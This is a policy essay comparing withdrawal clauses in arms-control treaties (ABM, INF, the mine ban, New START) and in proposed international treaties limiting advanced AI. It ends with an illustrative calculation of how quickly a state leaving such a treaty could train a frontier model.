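The note's point about better relations with Russia reads more like an argument from changed circumstances under the Vienna Convention, since better relations can hardly have jeopardized American supreme interests. Evans cites the lawyer Evan Penney's view that the Soviet collapse was too long ago to count as a good-faith reason, though the newer threats might. Another lawyer, Christer Ahlström, objected that the note described those threats only in general terms, and that the spread of missiles was not the subject of a treaty about missile defences. Evans is right to reject the second objection, because missile defences exist to stop missiles.

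The first objection is stronger. The note names no particular event after 1991. It only alludes to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Bush mentioned openly in his speech on the day of the note, and missile defences would not have stopped the airliners used in those attacks. Bush also gave the simpler reason that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to develop protection against missiles. But the treaty's purpose was to limit such protection, so this was a complaint about its terms rather than an extraordinary event.

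President Vladimir Putin accepted that the ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances, in a statement that Russia sent to the UN (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). He called the US decision to withdraw "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defences. The White House welcomed his statement the same day (*Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001).

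Putin also disclosed that the United States had "persistently proposed" that the two countries withdraw together and that Russia had refused. If Russia had agreed, Washington would have had much less need to show that extraordinary events justified its withdrawal, since parties can end a treaty by consent at any time. Putin instead wanted a new agreement that legally limited each side to 1,500 to 2,200 warheads. In May 2002, three weeks before the American withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which set the limit at 1,700 to 2,200. It was easier to leave than the ABM Treaty because either party could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason.

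Russia did retaliate by abandoning START II, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect. When Russia's parliament approved START II in April 2000, the ratification law listed the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to withdraw. As Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) shows, an American exit from the ABM Treaty was one of them. Russia gave up little, because START II had never entered into force. But the law shows that a government can say in advance which events it will treat as extraordinary. This warns its treaty partners, though it also means that one withdrawal can lead to another.

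The United States did what its notice had said it would do. In 2004 it began installing interceptor missiles in Alaska.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to comply. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, citing Russia's "continued noncompliance" as the extraordinary events.

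When American officials explained the withdrawal formula in the 1960s, they most often mentioned a violation by another party as the ground for using it. A violation fit the formula much better than the reasons given in 2001. The president did not need approval from Congress to invoke the formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*.

The United States also suspended its own obligations on the day it gave notice, relying on the customary rule that a material breach by one party allows the other to stop performing (Galbraith 2019, *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The six-month notice period therefore no longer guaranteed Russia any American restraint. It became a deadline, because the United States said the treaty would end unless Russia destroyed all the missiles, their launchers and associated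 equipment by then. Russia denied the violation, accused the United States of having long wanted to escape the treaty, and suspended its own participation the same day. The treaty remained in force for the next six months, but neither government considered itself bound by it.

In October 2018, when President Trump announced his plan to withdraw, America's European allies were reportedly dismayed. After consultations they gave it what NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called their "full support". The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, blamed years of Russian violations and called the treaty's collapse unavoidable. But she complained that two outside powers had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there". Germany had no formal say, because the withdrawal clause required notice only to the other party. China regretted the decision and later accused the United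 States of seeking a military advantage.

China was also part of the motive, because it had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. Russia had raised this problem with Washington more than a decade earlier, and Trump mentioned it alongside the Russian violation. Evans suspects that Russia hardly resisted the American exit because the treaty no longer suited Russia either. An additional motive does not make a withdrawal invalid, but it makes good faith harder to judge, since the United States could have had a genuine complaint about the 9M729 and also have wanted to leave for other reasons.

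The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. In a statement reposted in Equipo Nizkor's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), the American government held Russia "solely responsible". Less than three weeks later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia argued that the speed of the test proved bad faith. Some of the preparation must have happened while the treaty was still in force, but the United States had said since February that it no longer had to observe the treaty. The dispute about the test therefore depends on whether Russia had broken the treaty first.

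### Five exits from the mine ban

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". Its withdrawal clause, Article 20, omits the supreme-interests formula and lets a member leave for any reason, provided it explains its reasons in full and gives six months' notice. But a member engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over.

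Russia never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said their countries should leave, citing the growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland followed about two weeks later. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August.

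The UN Secretary-General, the convention's depositary, circulated the governments' explanations in notifications including *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025). Estonia called its withdrawal a "limited and proportionate response" to an existential threat. Latvia noted that it had destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010 and kept all its obligations, but had concluded that nothing else could replace mines in its defence. Poland wrote that an enemy might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Finland said outright that it was leaving so that it could reintroduce mines.

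These reasons would probably have satisfied a supreme-interests clause too. A full-scale invasion of a neighbouring country is extraordinary, and Russia's use of mines there connects the invasion to the treaty's subject matter. One objection is that all five states joined knowing that Russia was not a member. The states could answer that an aggressive Russia without treaty limits was a different danger from the one they had accepted.

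Critics objected to the consequences of the five withdrawals, but nobody seriously disputed the states' right to leave. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argued that the decision needlessly put civilians at risk, and the mine-clearance charity MAG asked the five to keep observing the treaty's norms after leaving. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes the withdrawals as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five had taken effect by 20 February 2026, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members.

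Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals can't have contributed much to that figure, because none took effect before 27 December.

Some of the departing states soon began planning to acquire mines again. Officials told Reuters that Lithuania and Finland were likely to produce them for themselves and for Ukraine, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (October 2026), Overton criticised Finland for planning to buy a million. Finland had finished destroying its previous stock of one million in August 2015, according to an article on ReliefWeb, the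 UN's humanitarian news service.

Finland's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty took six months, but it then had to rebuild its stock of mines from nothing. The treaty requires members to destroy their mines, so a state that leaves needs time before it can pose a threat. By contrast, a state that withdraws from the NPT can keep the enrichment plants and uranium it had as a member.

### Suspending a treaty without leaving it

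A state that suspends a treaty stops carrying out some or all of its obligations but remains a party. It does not have to wait out a notice period, and it can resume its obligations later without rejoining. The suspension may not be lawful, however.

Russia suspended its participation in New START rather than withdrawing from it. The 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It was due to end in February 2021, but the two governments extended it by five years, the maximum it allowed. Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023, nearly a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. He did not invoke the treaty's supreme-interests clause, which allowed withdrawal with three months' notice.

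Russia's foreign ministry justified suspending New START by alleging an American breach and a fundamental change of circumstances, including American hostility over Ukraine. It promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld data and inspections in response. Inspectors had not visited since the pandemic began in 2020, so neither side could check the other's promise to respect the limits in the way the treaty had intended. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without either party having given notice of withdrawal.

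Suspension had advantages for Russia over withdrawal. It ended the verification Russia objected to and put pressure on Washington, while the limits on American forces stayed in place. Withdrawal would have released the United States from those limits after three months.

Ukraine's moral case was stronger, but its legal case was weaker. Under Article 20 of the mine ban convention, its withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In a one-sentence notice reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), it instead informed the depositary that it had suspended the convention from 17 July 2025 "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention. Its suspension law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental change of circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

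In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examines the possible justifications for the suspension. A state's right to withdraw arguably includes a lesser right to suspend, but the conditions for withdrawal would then apply to the suspension too, so it would take effect only after the war. Ukraine cannot rely on a breach by Russia, which never joined the convention. Nor has the war made compliance impossible, since Ukraine can physically refrain from using mines.

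The remaining argument is changed circumstances, which Kolb notes no international tribunal has accepted since the Vienna Convention came into force. He still thinks Ukraine might have an argument. It may have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would never fight an invader who used mines freely, and it may not have foreseen that war. But a ban on using mines exists mainly for wartime, so a war is an odd reason to set it aside. Even a good argument would not have allowed Ukraine to act at once, because it first had to consult the other parties.

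Other parties to the Ottawa Convention rejected Ukraine's suspension of it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) explains that Switzerland decided the suspension was incompatible with international law. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names Norway, Belgium, Austria, New Zealand and Colombia among the other objectors. In December 2025 a meeting of the convention's members affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and addressed Ukraine as a continuing party. This was a clearer collective answer than NPT members have ever given about North Korea, but it did not give anyone the means to stop Ukraine from using mines.

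The result is hard on Ukraine, which Russia has invaded and which may not lawfully have any mines for use in its defence, while Finland, which is at peace, may stockpile a million. The wartime rule also gave Russia's other neighbours a reason to leave early, because a government cannot leave once an invasion has begun. Kolb worries that such rules may discourage states from joining humanitarian treaties.

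### How the clauses differ

In the table, "supreme interests" stands for the supreme-interests formula. Every clause that uses it also requires a statement of the extraordinary events.

| Treaty | Ground required | Notice period | Who is notified | Special limits | Exits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | None | 1 year | Depositary governments | No notice during the treaty's first year in force | None |
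| NPT (1968) | Supreme interests | 3 months | All parties; UN Security Council | None | North Korea (2003, disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Supreme interests | 3 months | All parties; UN Security Council | None | None |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | None | United States (2002) |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | None | United States (2019) |
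| START (1991) | Supreme interests | 6 months | The other party | Fixed term of 15 years | None; expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Supreme interests | 90 days | All parties; the treaty's Executive Council; depositary; UN Security Council | Duties under other international law continue, especially the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons | None |
| Mine ban convention (1997) | None, but the state must explain its reasons in full | 6 months | All parties; depositary; UN Security Council | No exit takes effect during an armed conflict; duties under other international law continue | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (2025); Finland and Poland (2026) |
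| New START (2010) | Supreme interests | 3 months, or longer if the notice says so | The other party | Fixed term of 10 years, extendable by up to 5 | None; Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Supreme interests | 12 months | Depositary | No exit takes effect during an armed conflict | None |

A state can leave the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with about three months' notice, but the mine ban requires six, so more dangerous weapons do not have longer notice periods. Finke (2026) calculates in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a four-month notice period would be at only the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so three months is short by general standards. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which its supporters wrote almost half a century after the NPT,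 requires 12 months.

Requiring a particular ground for withdrawal has made less difference than one might expect. The United States had to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, while Poland only had to explain its reasons, yet the American note of 2001 is no more specific than the Polish one. Other parties could not refuse the withdrawal in either case. A written explanation still has some use, because other governments can compare it with what the state does next. Finland said it wanted mines and then planned to buy them. North Korea said in January 2003 that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons, but it tested one in 2006.

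The clauses differ most in how they treat war. An armed attack is among the best reasons a state can have for leaving under the supreme-interests formula, but the mine ban doesn't let a state leave while it is in an armed conflict. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons combines the two rules, so a member could cite an invasion as its extraordinary event and then have to wait for the invasion to end before leaving. If the NPT had the same wartime rule, Iran could not have completed a withdrawal while it was fighting Israel and the United States. Ukraine's conduct suggests that a government that wanted to leave during a war might ignore the rule.

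Helfer explains that a bilateral treaty ends when one party leaves, while a multilateral treaty normally continues for the remaining parties. One exception is a convention on women's political rights, which would end if withdrawals left it with fewer than six parties.

A state that leaves a bilateral treaty also frees the other side from the treaty's limits. When the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia became free to deploy as many 9M729 missiles as it liked, and Washington had to decide that leaving was worth that. By contrast, when a state leaves the NPT, its neighbours are at first still bound not to build nuclear weapons. They can withdraw too, but they must give three months' notice, so they would start at least three months behind unless they had seen the withdrawal coming.

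## Withdrawal clauses in AI treaties and treaty drafts

No treaty limiting the development of advanced AI is in force. Governments have negotiated a convention on AI through the Council of Europe, but it deals with human rights and does not limit how powerful a system may be. Researchers wrote the withdrawal clauses for proposed treaties that would set such a limit.

No government appears to have tabled a draft of such a treaty by early December 2026, although several called for binding rules at the UN General Assembly in September. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wanted governments to explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Turkey's president asked for a common legal framework. More than twenty countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway calling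 for binding international oversight of the most capable AI models. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

A framework convention normally sets principles and creates institutions, and leaves specific limits to later agreements. Balakrishnan also said it was too late to call for a halt. Singapore's idea could therefore lead to a treaty with a withdrawal clause years before there is any limit on AI that a state might want to escape.

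### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties to the convention must identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party decides whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban (Article 16) and supervises its own compliance (Article 26). The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

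Article 35 lets a party leave "at any time" by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, who then informs the other parties. The party doesn't need specific grounds or have to explain its decision. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice was received, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. The notice period is therefore three to four months, slightly longer than the NPT's.

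Such an easy exit is reasonable for this convention because a state that left would get no head start in a dangerous technology, and its other human rights treaties would still bind it.

Nobody can use Article 35 yet because the convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then about three more months, so it cannot enter into force before February 2027. Until then, a signatory that changes its mind can decline to ratify.

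### The NPT formula with six months' notice

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earliest full drafts of a treaty limiting AI, and it follows the NPT closely. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and would ban human-level AI and artificial superintelligence regardless of training compute.

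Paragraph 5 of Article XIII repeats the NPT's supreme-interests formula almost word for word, including the phrase "in exercising its national sovereignty". The withdrawing state must still explain which extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it gives six months' notice instead of three and notifies only the depositary, the UN Secretary-General.

Miotti's draft also settles what happens when a state gives too little notice, which Article X leaves open. A withdrawal "will only take effect" six months after the depositary receives the notice, so a state that announced an immediate exit would plainly remain bound for the full six months. The wording does not deal with North Korea's argument that it could revive its suspended notice of 1993, because such a notice would already be well over six months old.

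Miotti gives no reasons for the clause or for choosing six months. The introduction says only that the treaty incorporates principles from the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier blueprint for an AI treaty. The clause doesn't require a departing member to notify the Security Council, which is surprising because Article II of the draft requires members to report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Council.

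A state that withdrew would keep all its computer chips. As a member, it would have had to report the locations of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft leaves inspections to later negotiations and to an agency that does not yet exist. If those negotiations failed, the other members might not have the kind of inventory that IAEA inspectors normally have when a state leaves the NPT. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so an early withdrawal could leave it with one member.

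### Twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips

The most demanding withdrawal clause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley that considers artificial superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. A conference version with the same title came out in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

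Members could keep large groups of AI chips only in monitored facilities. The limit for unmonitored chips is the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia processors that developers use to train AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Under Article XV, a member would leave as follows:

1. It decides that extraordinary events related to the agreement have jeopardized its supreme interests.
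2. It gives twelve months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would carry out the agreement.
3. During those twelve months it helps the agency and the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
4. It sends its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or permanently disables them.
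5. After it leaves, it remains subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Article XII defines these actions, which include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizures of chips, and military strikes on hardware. A member may take them against any state, inside or outside the agreement, but they must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. Article XV adds that a departing state "acknowledges" that its cooperation helps to avoid such actions, an implicit warning that it may face them if it refuses to cooperate.

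Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because superintelligence is so dangerous and because, if one country left to race for it, others might follow. They cite North Korea, which kept building nuclear weapons despite Security Council resolutions and sanctions. They chose twelve months' notice to leave ample time to remove or disable the chips, and note that the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. They acknowledge that the duty to surrender equipment goes further than any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find.

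Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, as their precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. It supports only part of their proposal, because the Security Council adopted it collectively and did not authorise force, whereas Article XII would let a single member decide to attack. For the use of force they cite other cases, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025, but Iran was still in the NPT at the time.

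The draft does not require a state to surrender its chips before it can withdraw. If the chip clusters were still running after twelve months, the state would have broken its obligations but would apparently be out of the agreement. The notice provision also keeps the NPT's "in advance" wording, so a government could still argue about the effect of giving less than twelve months' notice.

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger measures that they left out of the text:

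- The United States and China could install "killswitches" in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that need regular approval from several countries. If a country withdrew, the others could stop approving its licences.
- Members could keep their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

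All three would give other governments control over the chips before any state gave notice of withdrawal, so those governments would not need the departing state's cooperation. A government might be reluctant to accept these measures because another country could misuse that control while the government was still complying with the treaty.

### The same clause under a different authority

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute. Its withdrawal clause is almost identical, with the same formula, twelve-month period and duty to give up chips. The annotations describe the text as illustrative and state that its writers "are not well-versed in international law".

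The main difference is who supervises the withdrawal. In this version the notice goes to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members, and it decides most matters by majority. If India withdrew, the agency would oversee the removal of its chips. Scher and colleagues would instead have American and Chinese officials take part directly. They argue that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on an international body alone, and that an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve the changes.

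The two drafts also differ on inspections after a leading power gives notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require consensus on the Executive Council for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so if China gave notice, it could block inspections of its own suspected sites for as long as it kept its seat. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of the fifteen council members could order the inspections.

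The right to withdraw matters more to smaller countries under the US-led and Chinese-led agreement, because the Executive Council can amend it for everyone. A member that disliked an amendment could do little except leave, and it would lose its chips if it left. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a single member can block an amendment by rejecting it.

*If Anyone Builds It* also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without the agency's permission is trying to build superintelligence. A state that withdrew and then trained a large model for medical research could therefore be treated as a threat. Members could ask the council to approve an exception for such work.

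### Why Finke recommends four months

Finke reaches a much shorter notice period by asking what might make a responsible member want to leave. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, that some weaker state has stayed outside, and that members have no technical means of switching off each other's chips. His reasoning is as follows:

1. The outside state obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them.
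2. Members should have time to leave the treaty and stay ahead of it.
3. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. (The fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take twelve.)
4. The notice period should therefore be four months.

Separately, the comparison with 86 other agreements puts four months at the 28th percentile, so the period would not be unusual.

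A notice period usually gives the remaining members time to respond to a departure, which is why critics of the NPT want a longer one. Finke wants to keep it short so that the departing member has time to respond to an outsider. A member that gave notice on the day an outsider began building a data centre would be free to train a larger model when the data centre was ready, but any delay in noticing the construction or deciding what to do would put it behind.

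With twelve months' notice, the outsider could have eight months to train its model while the member was still bound. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so eight months could be enough to change who leads. Scher and colleagues would answer that members should stop the outsider, by force if necessary, instead of racing it. The choice between four months and twelve therefore depends largely on whether members can prevent other countries from building superintelligence, because if they can, the longer period does them little harm.

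Finke warns that his four-month figure depends on construction times and could be too long if the smallest data centre the treaty restricts is easy to build. This is a serious problem at the limit of 10²⁴ operations that the other drafts use. A thousand H100s running at half speed would reach that limit in a little over three weeks, and a state could put that many chips in an existing data centre. The four-month figure fits a treaty with a much higher limit that only a frontier data centre could reach.

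Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if an outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Otherwise he would omit it, because governments have used such clauses controversially in the NPT and the ABM Treaty, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was relatively successful. The naval treaty is weak support for having no exit, because by Finke's own account it let any party end it without giving a reason, after about fourteen years and with two years' notice. It is better evidence for a period in which nobody may leave, followed by a long notice period.

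Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a member might be able to leave by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks the most likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the convention requires that the change was unforeseen, and a member would struggle to show this if the parties had left out the clause because they had considered the danger and thought it remote.

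Otherwise Finke would allow withdrawal, for reasons similar to Helfer's general case for exit clauses. He adds that governments may change their minds about AI faster than in other fields, and that a member that feels trapped is especially likely to cheat if nobody can switch off its chips. He would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or on a two-year extension. A member could then escape the agreement by waiting for the term to end and refusing both options.

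### The clauses beside Article X

| Text | Ground for leaving | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Must the state explain the events? | Duties when leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article X | Supreme interests | 3 months | All parties; UN Security Council | Yes | None |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 35 | None | 3 to 4 months | The organisation's Secretary General | No | None |
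| Miotti, Article XIII | Supreme interests | 6 months | Depositary | Yes | None |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XV | Supreme interests | 12 months | Coalition Technical Body | No | Give up or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| If Anyone Builds It, Article XV | Supreme interests | 12 months | International Superintelligence Agency | No | Give up or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
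| Finke (recommendation only) | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

All three full drafts of a treaty limiting AI keep the word "decides" from Article X, so a withdrawing state would still judge its own reasons. None of them explains why a treaty meant to prevent human extinction should let that state make the judgement. The drafts probably keep this wording because governments are used to it and might refuse to join without it.

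The drafts by Scher and colleagues and If Anyone Builds It do not require a withdrawing state to state the extraordinary events behind its decision, although the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of their models, does. The omission seems to be a mistake, because under Article XII the other members may have to decide whether a departing state is about to build superintelligence, and its written reasons would be useful evidence. A government that left because a rival was cheating poses a different problem from one that left because it thought the danger was exaggerated.

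Article X requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council, but none of the drafts do. This omission is probably less serious than the missing statement of reasons, because any government could still raise a withdrawal at the Council, and the United States and China, the two countries whose exit would matter most, could each veto a binding response.

The mine ban convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons delay a state's withdrawal until the end of any armed conflict it is involved in. No AI treaty draft adopts this rule. A state at war would have a strong reason to want unrestricted military AI, and under these drafts it could cite the war as its extraordinary event and leave on the ordinary timetable.

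The duty to surrender chips is the largest departure from Article X, and it follows from a different bargain. The NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, while *If Anyone Builds It* would allow only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state that leaves the treaty must therefore surrender those chips. Opponents of new conditions on leaving the NPT object that they would rewrite a treaty already ratified. That objection would not apply here, because every member would have accepted the duty when it joined. The duty also covers equipment that a country made itself, which nuclear supply contracts do not.

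But the equipment named in Article XV is all hardware. A departing state must cooperate in certifying that it cannot "deploy" dangerous AI. That might cover models it has already trained, but the clause does not require the state to hand them over or delete them. A model is a set of numbers that someone can copy onto a storage device, so inspectors could watch every chip leave the country without knowing whether a copy of a model remained.

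## How withdrawal could undo a treaty limiting AI

A treaty that capped training compute but let members keep their AI chips would have the same loophole as the NPT. A government could join, build large data centres, run only permitted AI on them for years, and then give notice of withdrawal. On the day its obligations ended, it could start a training run that the treaty had prohibited, without ever having violated the treaty.

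Applying the nuclear argument to AI relies on analogy and on the illustrative calculations below, which do not come from any of the treaty drafts.

### What a member could lawfully build up

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members could own any number of chips in monitored facilities and use them to run existing AI models. The largest data centres already hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. Members could also keep making chips under supervision. The draft does not limit power stations or grid connections, and engineers could maintain their skills on permitted projects such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. A government could justify all of this as ordinary economic policy, and might not intend to leave the treaty.

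Scher and colleagues foresaw that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, and Article VI of their draft has two provisions against this. The first lets the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) limit how many AI chips members make each year. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and modestly expanding approved uses, while "preventing stockpiling" that would shorten the time a member needs to build superintelligence after it leaves. The second requires the Council's unanimous approval before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment, even to another member, and the Council must consider the risk that the recipient will withdraw. The rules for selling chips between members are looser, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

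The production limit is sensible, but the draft gives no number and does not require the Council to set one. The United States and China would each have to agree to restrict their own industries. The limit would also take years to have much effect on breakout time, because it covers only new chips and leaves existing ones in use until they wear out.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke away might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to keep the benefits of current AI and were optimistic that inspections and enforcement could stop a breakout.

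Some proposals to slow AI would leave all the hardware in place. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies move chips from research on more capable models to other work, such as serving customers, with an independent auditor checking that they do. In its example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing. The paper presents this as a stopgap that might gain a year. If governments wrote such a scheme into a treaty, a state that withdrew could reverse it almost at once, because its chips would already be installed and running.

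### What nobody can hand back

A departing state would still have the public models, besides any secret copies of its own. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these have freely available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In their draft, they accept that people will keep using these models and limit further training of them to 10²³ operations, but that limit would no longer bind a state that had left.

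A state that withdraws also keeps what its engineers know. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have a research staff of about 5,000, and think the people critical to frontier development number in the hundreds. Their draft would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, but only while the state was a member. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario built around an American-Chinese deal in 2029, would instead make all AI research public. This would let members check on each other more easily, but any member that left would take the best methods known with it.

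A state that kept the buildings, cooling and power supply of its empty data centres would only have to find new chips after withdrawing. This could save it roughly the four to twelve months that Finke estimates it takes to build a frontier data centre.

Copied models have become more valuable since Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. They wanted to stop training before anyone had a dangerous model, and warned that otherwise a treaty would also have to control how people run models. They thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR, an independent evaluator, has since estimated that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half,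 because the company would also have increased the computing power it gives its researchers. Even if the share is below half, a state that left the treaty with a copied model and enough chips to run it would have considerable automated research labour.

### A worked example

Suppose that a state leaves the treaty in order to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Nobody knows whether that is enough to be dangerous, but it is a reasonable benchmark for a frontier model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, including some that advanced the frontier, as its chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The example makes four assumptions:

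- Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic.
- All the chips work on a single training run without interruption.
- The state starts on the day it leaves, with its data, software and electricity ready.
- It obtains no more chips afterwards.

The time the run takes is then:

Days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second × 86,400)

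For 100,000 chips: 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29 days

The table adds this time to the notice periods in Article X (three months), Finke's recommendation (four), Miotti's draft (six) and the draft by Scher and colleagues (twelve).

| Chips left at exit | Training time after exit | From notice to finished model: 3 months' notice | 4 months' notice | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
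| 100,000 | 29 days | 119 days | 149 days | 209 days | 394 days |
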